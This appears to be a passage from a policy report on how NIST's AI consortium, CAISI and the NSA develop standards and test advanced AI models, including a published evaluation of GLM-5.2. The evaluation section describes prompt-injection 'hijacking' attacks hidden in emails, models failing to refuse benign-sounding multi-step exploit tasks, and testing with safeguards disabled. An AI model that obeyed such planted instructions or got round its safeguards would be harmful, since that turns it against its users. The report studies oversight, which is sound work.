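Control of information is a more serious problem, because NIST cannot make a developer hand over anything. Members choose which models and data to contribute, so a company could offer a model that it expects to do well and withhold a more troubling one. There is a precedent outside the consortium. One interviewee noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when releasing certain data was normal in the industry. Another task group is writing templates for documenting AI models and data, and NIST wants these to build on existing best practices. Developers write much of the existing documentation. If they have never disclosed what is in their training data, a template based on their practices may leave it out.

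Staff time probably affects influence more than is obvious from the rules. Whoever writes the text between meetings chooses the examples and thresholds to which everyone else reacts. In the earlier estimate, a large developer supplied twelve times as many hours as a small non-profit, which could favour large companies, but that estimate rests on assumed staffing. Two interviewees similarly said that industry has more resources in standards bodies and can end up over-represented. NIST could partly settle this by publishing how many people each type of member has named in its contracts.

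People also move between government and industry, which can affect policy even if nobody does anything corrupt. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid making enemies there, and a former official knows whom to contact in government. The interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in AI policy. Some did not think it was a major problem yet, while one expected the problem to grow because companies would want to hire the people who had written the first rules.

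Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the institute that the consortium was set up to support, as Government Technology reported in February 2024. She left the government in 2025 and later joined Anthropic, a member of the consortium. Her move does not show that she favoured Anthropic while in office or that the company gained any influence over the consortium's work afterwards. Companies in the consortium also pay their own engineers to work alongside NIST's staff. This helps the research, but it may lead NIST's staff to see problems much as their industry colleagues do.

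### Three replies, and what they leave open

One reply to these worries is that NIST needs the companies. They know how their models behave in use and which tests are practical, and a method written without them could easily be useless. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is desirable when it gives officials expertise they lack. But officials who lack expertise also struggle to tell good advice from self-serving advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise "are not disinterested".

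Universities and independent testers can check some of developers' claims, but many depend on those developers for models, computing power or money. Wei and colleagues recommend more funding for NIST and more technical expertise in government and civil society. They also want people outside industry to have early access, because the first draft often determines how everyone frames the problem. In the consortium, this would mean involving non-industry members before a task group settles on its approach.

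NIST's final authority is another safeguard, because a company can argue for a weak test but cannot force the agency to adopt one. This protects the public as long as NIST has the knowledge to recognise a weak test and the political support to reject it, and both are uncertain. A developer that loses an argument in a task group can take it to NIST's superiors or to Congress, where industry is well represented. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. When a draft leaves out an important risk, NIST can correct the omission only if somebody notices it.

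The third reply is that the consortium's work binds nobody, so company influence over it matters little. But buyers and lawmakers may later make a voluntary test method compulsory without knowing about the compromises that went into it.

Companies can also benefit from a method staying voluntary. If politicians believe that industry and NIST are already dealing with a problem, they may see less need for a law. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried that AI companies' voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation in this way. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's finding that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favor AI companies. A company could therefore contribute honestly to a good test method and still benefit if the method takes the place of a stricter law, though whether the public loses depends on how good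 that law would have been.

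## What does the consortium produce, and how does its work become a standard?

The US consortium mainly supplies NIST with comments, templates and draft text for documents that NIST publishes itself. It cannot issue standards, and it is hard to name a finished document that is clearly its own work. Its clearest route to a standard is two "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST writes with outside help and then submits to a private standards organisation. NIST released a public draft of one, on documenting AI models and datasets, in July 2026. That draft will probably take years to become an international standard, even if nothing goes wrong.

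### What the groups worked on, then and now

The original consortium had five working groups, and in May 2026 NIST announced six task groups for the new one. The table pairs them by subject. NIST has described only the chemical and biological group as continuing an earlier group, so the other pairings are approximate.

| Subject | Working group in the original consortium | Task group announced in 2026 | What changed |
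|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Moved from managing risks to a tool kit for assessing them |
| AI-made pictures, sound and text | Synthetic content | None | Dropped |
| Measuring what AI can do | Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Broadened to gaps in the whole field |
| Weaknesses of models | Red-teaming | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Partly kept, now for intelligence analysis |
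| Safety and security | Safety and security | Chemical and Biological Security | Narrowed; restarts an earlier task group |
| Testing process | None | AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Added |
| Documentation | None | AI Documentation Cards | Added |

The restarted chemical and biological group was not one of the original five, so the old consortium presumably formed it later. It is now the only one of the six that addresses a specific kind of catastrophic misuse. In 2023 NIST asked for benchmarks focused on "capabilities that could potentially cause harm", but the new evaluation group has no such focus. The planned Task Group 8, on containing AI agents, would restore some attention to advanced systems.

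The six groups have different tasks. NIST expects templates from the documentation group and a tool kit from the risk group, while the chemical and biological group is only to "share insights" on new approaches to measurement. That may be sensible, since a detailed public test for dangerous biological knowledge could help people who want to do harm. But it means outsiders may never see a document they could use to judge the group.

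BENGAL is harder to classify. It is meant to look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. These problems would have been familiar to a safety researcher in 2023, but the intended user is now an intelligence analyst. An analyst who asks a language model to summarise a hundred intercepted messages needs to know whether it has invented one of them. Hospitals have a similar need, so the results could be useful outside intelligence work if NIST publishes them. Publication is uncertain. PolicyRisk reports that national-security research in the consortium will have additional security requirements, which NIST was to settle after the launch, and it is unclear whether they will apply to BENGAL.

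Synthetic content is the clearest loss. NIST also considered the subject for a zero draft in 2025 but did not choose it. NIST may return to the subject if it extends the zero drafts project beyond the pilot.

### How NIST rewrote the purpose

In its 2026 notice, NIST kept most of the sentence that defines the consortium's purpose but removed the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy". In 2023, NIST wanted measurement techniques that would promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. It now wants techniques that promote "the development and use of AI", and still requires them to be "proven, scalable, and interoperable".

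NIST similarly shortened its list of reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement. In 2023, it gave four: to manage the broad risks of AI, help protect the public and the planet, reduce market uncertainties, and encourage innovation. For the relaunch in May 2026, NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, used nearly the same sentence but gave only innovation as a reason.

The consortium also has new aims. According to NIST, it will help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote the use of AI technology developed in the United States. Promoting American products can conflict with measuring them. If a task group found a serious weakness in a leading American model, publishing the finding would serve measurement but could hinder promotion. NIST refuses to endorse members' products, which helps a little but does not settle what a task group should do in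 such a case.

The wording may matter less than it seems to. A method for detecting leaked personal data works equally well whether the goal is called "trustworthy AI" or "AI". In its July FAQ, NIST promised that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue", and several of the task groups are evidence that it will.

The consortium's purpose matters more when members disagree about what to work on. In 2024, a civil rights group that wanted a test for unfair treatment of loan applicants could argue that the test belonged under "responsible use". The group can still propose the test today, but it would do better to argue that banks will not adopt AI systems without one.

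### Documents that the consortium may have shaped

NIST published three sets of guidance in 2024 and early 2025 whose subjects closely match those of the original working groups. AI 600-1, from July 2024, is a guide to the risks of generative AI and a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. AI 100-4, from November 2024, surveys technical ways to label synthetic content, trace its origin and detect it. AI 800-1 advises developers on keeping their most capable models from being misused, and NIST issued drafts of it in July 2024 and January 2025.

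The match in subject does not prove that the consortium wrote any of these documents. Biden's 2023 executive order assigned NIST work on these subjects before the consortium had any members. NIST released the first public drafts of AI 600-1 and AI 100-4 at the end of April 2024, less than three months after the consortium's launch, so members had a better chance of influencing the final versions than the first drafts.

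For AI 600-1, NIST credits another outside group, the Generative AI Public Working Group, which it had started with volunteers in June 2023, several months before it called for consortium members. Some organisations probably took part in both, which makes it even harder to separate the two groups' contributions. It is also unclear how much of AI 100-4 or AI 800-1 came from the consortium. Minutes of the groups' meetings or marked-up drafts might show which passages members wrote or changed, but an acknowledgement would not.

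NIST's more recent guidance on testing comes from CAISI. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, that CAISI released at the end of January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI recommends that, before they begin, evaluators write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result. A benchmark of school mathematics questions, for example, may be a poor guide to whether a bank should let a model approve loans, even if it measures the model's school mathematics well.

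This is close to the work of the consortium's evaluation group, but CAISI released the draft four months before NIST announced that group. The draft on measuring uplift (SP 2400-801), open for comment until 22 February, also comes from the institute. Consortium members may have helped with either draft. But NIST can evidently publish guidance on evaluation without presenting it as the consortium's work, and any member can comment on these drafts as a member of the public.

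### From topic to zero draft

The zero drafts are the only current documents for which NIST has explicitly named the consortium as a source. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by Jesse Dunietz, lists four sources of input: the consortium, emails, listening sessions that outside organisations arrange, and the AI Standards Coordination Working Group, which brings together federal agencies. Dunietz leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, so the slides are good evidence that the consortium contributes, although they do not show how much.

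NIST began the project in March 2025 because people kept asking for AI standards to be written quickly and with help from many more kinds of expert, which are hard to reconcile. NIST hopes to achieve both by collecting opinions before formal standardisation begins, so that the standards organisation can start from a thorough draft.

The table follows the draft on documentation through each stage. NIST controls the text up to its submission and has little control afterwards.

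| Stage | Where the documentation draft stands | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | NIST offered four topics in 2025 and chose two | NIST, after public input | NIST |
| Outline | Published in September 2025; comments until 17 October | NIST, after public input | NIST |
| Public draft | Published in July 2026; comments until 16 September | NIST, after public input | NIST |
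| Final zero draft | The next step | NIST | NIST |
| Submission to the US committee, INCITS/AI | Still to come | INCITS/AI, in preparing its proposal | INCITS/AI, by not proposing it |
| International proposal | Still to come | The countries on the international committee | The same countries, by vote |
| International drafting | Still to come | Experts whom those countries send | The same countries, by vote |
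| Final vote and publication | Still to come | The committee, in response to comments | Countries that vote against it |

It is unclear whether NIST has finished revising the draft since the comment period closed. On its project page, NIST described the next version only as "possibly final", so there may be another round of comments before it submits anything.

#### What changed along the way

The original topic was documentation of "system and data characteristics". By the outline stage, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) had narrowed this to datasets and models. The difference matters because people usually use a model as part of a system, such as a chatbot, which combines the model with a user interface, instructions from the company and often a separate program that blocks dangerous answers.

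The outline was open for comment from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, objected that the outline left out systems. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, as reported in CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It wanted NIST to at least acknowledge the importance of systems and commit to covering them in future work.

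NIST did not restore coverage of whole systems in its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The draft explains that practices for documenting systems are less mature and leaves the subject to future work. That gives the Center part of what it asked for but does not commit NIST to doing the work by any date. The consortium may take it up, since its documentation group is supposed to produce templates for systems as well as for models and datasets.

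Although the Center is a member of the consortium, it objected through the public consultation. Membership evidently does not replace that route, and the Center may have preferred to have its objection on the record.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, also commented on the outline. It praised the outline for distinguishing between audiences and thought that public-facing documentation could benefit from more standardisation. The July draft deals only with public-facing documentation. This is close to what the Chamber wanted, but others may have asked for the same thing, and NIST may have been planning it anyway.

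#### What the draft would require

The draft gives advice on producing documentation and includes two templates, one for datasets and one for models. Amironesei and Dunietz use the vocabulary of international standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A developer that publishes no documentation would break no rule, but one that claimed its documentation conformed would have to meet every "shall" requirement. A customer or an auditor could then check the claim.

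NIST says these requirements are few, and much of the advice leaves the developer considerable freedom. Organisations should design their documentation around their own objectives and leave out private and proprietary information. There are good reasons to omit such information, since detailed documentation can help attackers and expose people whose data is in a training set. But a developer could also use the advice on proprietary information to justify saying very little about its training data, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the secrecy was necessary.

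The definition of a model is just as important. It covers the architecture (the model's design) and the parameters (the numbers it learns in training), but not guardrail classifiers, the separate programs that check a model's answers and block dangerous ones. Two companies could offer the same model, one with a good guardrail and one with none, and both could conform with nearly identical documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge the problem and ask reviewers for help, having found no principled way to include some components without including whole systems.

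Standard templates would still be useful. A buyer could compare two models without working out where each developer had put its test results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that the templates could be a starting point for organisations that cannot afford to design their own. This would help a start-up much more than a large developer that already has a documentation team.

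### The vote on an international standard

NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI agrees, it will propose the draft to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Belonging to the consortium does not give a member a vote in either committee. From this point, Amironesei and Dunietz write, NIST will be "just one voice among many", and the agency does not expect to maintain the document itself.

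The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body and each with one vote. They first decide whether to accept the project, and enough of them must also promise to send experts. The experts then revise the text, sometimes heavily, before the countries vote on a draft standard.

At that point at least two-thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the committee's work must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions do not count. If 30 countries vote, all of them taking part in the work, 20 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds rule, but the draft would fail because the ten votes against would be a third of the total. It would need 23 votes in favour, so eight countries together could block it, though the United States could not pass or block it alone.

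This gives a company or campaign group that lost an argument at NIST another chance. Suppose a consumer group wants guardrail classifiers in the model template. It can argue for this in NIST's public consultations and, if it is a member, in the consortium's documentation group. If NIST refuses, the consumer group can try to persuade INCITS/AI, or ask allies abroad to raise the matter through their own national bodies. A developer that dislikes the result can do the same, and large developers have more staff to send.

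ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. NIST hopes to shorten this by submitting its text at what Dunietz calls "an advanced stage". But sixteen months passed between the project's start and the first full public draft, and NIST still had to revise it. The pilot will speed up standardisation only if the thorough draft saves more time in the international committee than NIST spent preparing it. Nobody can judge this yet, because neither zero draft is known to have reached that committee.

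### The draft on testing

The other zero draft, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, is more relevant to safety but further behind. These processes are meant to establish whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. NIST had published only an outline by the end of July 2026. The consortium has a task group devoted to this draft, so members may have more influence on it than they had on the documentation draft, which NIST was already far along in preparing for publication when it announced the new groups.

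NIST plans a general framework built around requirements that each organisation defines for itself, rather than a list of tests that a safe model must pass. The draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". A company could follow it closely while testing whether its customer-service chatbot answers questions about refunds correctly. The framework would call for testing whether the chatbot can be talked into explaining how to make a poison only if the company had made that a requirement.

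Starting with such a general framework is defensible, because specific tests go out of date quickly and an international standard is slow to change. A shared framework may also help a buyer notice that a supplier has never defined what its system must not do. But such a standard would mostly regulate how a company organises its testing, and would leave the hardest decision, how safe the system must be, to the company or its customers.

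### How a voluntary document gains force

A NIST document can become compulsory without NIST gaining any power to enforce it. SP 800-53, for example, is a NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as limits on who may log in to a system. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. A cloud company therefore has to follow the catalogue only if it wants federal customers. Many of its private customers probably get the same controls, since running two versions of a service is expensive.

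The same could happen with AI. In 2026 NIST released a draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, which is voluntary for the private sector. According to the law-firm article published by Mondaq, agencies may incorporate it into contracts once it is final. The firm therefore advises companies to comment while it is still a draft and to make sure the obligations are flexible enough.

A government department could write a requirement from a final NIST document into a contract without waiting for an international vote, perhaps years before SC 42 finished a standard on the same subject. A private buyer could do so even sooner. If a hospital's contract for an AI system requires documentation that follows NIST's template, the supplier has to provide it, and the hospital can sue if the supplier does not.

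Courts and regulators can also give a document weight, even if no contract requires companies to follow it. After a data breach, they may have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and they can compare its conduct with published guidance. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" in this way. This is a prediction by lawyers, who may gain clients if companies believe it, and a court could still find that a company took reasonable care without following the profile.

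A statute can make compliance with NIST guidance part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of AI 600-1, NIST's guide to generative AI, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

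The Texas Act gives a legal defence to companies that follow AI 600-1, but does not require anyone to follow it. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence involves without another vote in the Texas legislature.

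## Who tests the AI models, the consortium or government agencies?

Government agencies test the models. NIST's 2023 contract template keeps tests of specific models that raise national security concerns outside the consortium. The statement that members may make includes a warning that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium. CAISI, the main government tester, makes separate agreements with individual developers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has had its own role in judging which models are unusually good at cyberattacks.

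Consortium members can still run AI models as part of their work. A task group designing a benchmark might test a draft on ten models to find out whether the questions are too easy, or whether two graders mark the same answer differently. CAISI instead runs tests to learn about the model itself, for example whether it can break into a bank's network, and reports the results to the developer and to other agencies.

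There are practical reasons for keeping the testing separate from the consortium. A developer may have to hand over a version of its model without its usual safeguards, and few would give that to a group that includes their main competitors. Some testers also need classified information that most consortium members aren't allowed to see. But the separation leaves the consortium's universities and non-profits out of the tests that probably matter most for public safety. Some of them, such as METR, do test advanced models, but they get access directly from the developers.

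### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements with individual developers let it examine a model before public release, test it again afterwards and do research with the developer. It signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The agreements are separate from consortium membership, so a developer could belong to the consortium for years without showing CAISI an unreleased model.

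In the May announcement, CAISI wrote that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It probably meant its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, since it called the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI new. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) instead describes a renegotiated deal with those three companies.

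The terms are mostly secret. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it expected to impose based on the results. Outsiders can't tell how early a developer has to provide a model, whether it may hold some models back, or whether CAISI needs the developer's permission to publish. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer could presumably withdraw, although it might be reluctant to explain why to a government that is also a customer.

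According to NIST, CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and those from chemical weapons, so it would probably not check whether a model rejects job applicants because of their race. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave, in the systems of foreign adversaries.

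### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI has described the usual steps in evaluating an unreleased model, though outsiders cannot follow an individual evaluation from start to finish. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in eight weeks.

The developer first gives CAISI access to the model, probably through the developer's cloud service, which is how CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models in tests it published in July 2026. CAISI's staff can then send the model tasks without holding a copy of it. This protects the developer's most valuable property, but the tests run on a service that the developer controls.

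Next, the developer often provides a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI says developers do this because a tester who got only refusals could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or its safeguards were blocking it. The results are closer to what a criminal could get by bypassing the safeguards than to what an ordinary customer gets.

Other agencies can then join the testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists that a measurement agency would not normally employ. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (20 November 2024) lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of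 Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests, share equipment and red-team models together. If a model answered a question about nuclear material, for instance, staff at a national laboratory could judge which parts were dangerous and which were standard textbook material.

Press accounts in May somewhat overstated what was new. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as a new group that will do the testing, but TRAINS was nearly eighteen months old, and CAISI had said only that evaluators from across government "may participate". Nextgov/FCW wrote that the models would undergo testing in classified environments. CAISI made the weaker claim that the agreements support such testing, so CAISI may do much of the work outside classified environments.

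After the tests, CAISI tells the developer what it found. If testers got the model to produce a working attack on a common web browser, the developer could train the model to refuse, add a filter, sell the model only to known customers or postpone the release. It could also do nothing, since CAISI seeks "voluntary product improvements" and has no power to stop a release. Agencies that took part also know the results, which could help them prepare their own defences.

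CAISI then publishes the results or keeps them private. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that had not yet been released. That number is hard to interpret because it covers tests both before and after release, may count one model several times, and does not measure how often developers changed anything as a result.

Publication has become less likely since then. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*, relayed an account from unnamed people that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI published one on a Chinese model five weeks later, so the instruction, if the account is right, may have been aimed mainly at reports on American models. By early November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center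 for AI safety* (2026), ABC News' copy of the Associated Press story on the institute. In August, Congress had already begun asking why. CAISI has since released its draft on measuring uplift, so it still publishes at least some work on methods.

The same story raised doubts about CAISI's independence. Two anonymous former officials said a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The arrangement may matter more because CAISI has had no stable leadership to resist pressure. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

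### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

The most recent evaluation CAISI is known to have published is of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to test it. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation.

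CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. They did not use Z.ai's own service, so customers of that service might see somewhat different behaviour. Running large models takes a lot of computing power, and MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST has looked for companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI.

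The table compares GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The scores are percentages, with margins of error of up to 4.5 points.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
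| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models did so well in science and mathematics that these scores are of little use for ranking them. The gaps are much larger in cybersecurity and on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and 19 points behind on PortBench. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference between these two gaps, but the benchmarks also use different tasks.

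Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this claim on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. Buyers could not have learned this from Z.ai's own results.

CAISI compared models across many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It put the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, from February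 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in overall ability and four months behind in cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to develop an attack over many steps but did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. None of 31 publicly known "hijacking" attacks worked on it. These attacks hide instructions in, say, an email to make an AI agent that reads it work for the attacker. CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, so the refusals offer only limited protection.

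According to the report, CAISI tested the abilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview using versions with the outer layer of safeguards disabled, while the public versions have it enabled. The models' American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably had to arrange this, which suggests that they were cooperating with CAISI in practice as well as on paper.

CAISI credits the benchmarks in its evaluation to its own staff, OpenAI and university researchers, and none to the consortium. It ran some of them with Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. Consortium members may have helped informally, but CAISI could evidently do a thorough evaluation without a benchmark credited to the consortium.

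CAISI has also published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. In NIST's announcement of one evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", which might make readers wonder whether CAISI was measuring foreign models or campaigning against them. The GLM-5.2 assessment is more even-handed, since CAISI acknowledged the model's strengths and gave enough detail for other laboratories to repeat most of the public benchmarks.

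### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

A second government route for testing began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order deals with models that are especially good at cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. This helps explain why the security agencies have the leading role and need only consult NIST's director and other officials.

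The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the White House's national cyber director. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

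Secrecy keeps the test questions from leaking and stops hostile governments from learning which kinds of attack worry the United States. But it also prevents independent experts from checking whether the threshold makes sense.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is a covered frontier model and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order does not define these partners, but operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, are likely candidates because another part of the order encourages giving them access to such models. Early access would let them find and fix weaknesses before criminals had a similar tool.

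The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners and are not a waiting period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 July and to everyone on 1 September. The government could then have it from 1 June, three months before the public. If the developer brought the public release forward to 2 July, the order would not stop it.

The order also does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. In May, *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House was considering an order that might require government approval before a model could be deployed. Under the final version, the NSA can classify a model as unusually dangerous in cybersecurity, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

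It is unclear how well the framework works or which developers use it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order also overlaps with CAISI's work. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cyber risks, while the NSA and its partners run the classified process. A developer with a powerful new model might deal with both CAISI and the NSA. The NSA's participation in the TRAINS taskforce could help the agencies avoid repeating each other's tests, but the order does not mention the taskforce.

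### Should one office set the standard and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmarks missed a new kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the same office that overlooked the attack would confirm the result.

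Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They do not depend on money from AI developers, and the ones Liu names already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

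The order partly addresses the objection by involving more than one office. The NSA must develop the benchmarks with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult several other officials before making a determination. But all these bodies belong to the executive branch, and the officials consulted have no veto, so their advice is a weaker check than a review by someone who does not answer to the president.

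Defenders of the order could also argue that outside assessors would slow the process when the government may have a model for only 30 days, and that every additional organisation makes a leak more likely. Liu accepts that assessors would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already work with the agencies.

Those existing ties also weaken the proposal. The centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. They could still catch honest technical errors, which is most of what Liu wants from them. The case for published criteria is stronger, because a hospital could learn how to qualify without anyone revealing a classified benchmark.

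### Who does what

NIST also has a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that is separate from both CAISI's agreements and the order. Kelley reported its launch in July. NIST has long run similar programmes for other technologies, such as face recognition, in which companies submit their software and NIST publishes the scores. If it does the same for AI models, buyers could compare American products on data that the developers had not seen. It is not yet clear whether NIST will publish the results this way.

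CAISI runs tests and also develops testing methods, sometimes with partners outside the consortium. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. This could help when a developer does not want to reveal its model and the government does not want to reveal its test questions. CAISI and OpenMined signed a separate CRADA for the work, according to NIST.

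Unless Congress puts CAISI into law, a commerce secretary can rename it or change its duties, as Lutnick did in 2025. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The table shows how the work is divided. The government has the most control over what happens after a test when it is the customer, because a buyer can refuse a product that does badly. CAISI has agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

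| Route | Who writes the methods | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consortium | Members and NIST; NIST decides | Members may try out methods, but NIST evaluates no commercial products here | Members, and the public if NIST publishes | NIST, by changing the method |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | CAISI and other agencies | CAISI, sometimes with agencies from TRAINS | The developer and the agencies involved; the public only if CAISI publishes | The developer, by changing, limiting or delaying the model |
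| CAISI's tests of foreign open-weight models | CAISI, companies and universities | CAISI | The public, when CAISI publishes | Buyers, by choosing another model |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA | Federal agencies; the NSA's director makes the determination | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer, by limiting release; trusted partners, by fixing weaknesses |
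| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Probably NIST | Unclear | Probably buyers and developers |
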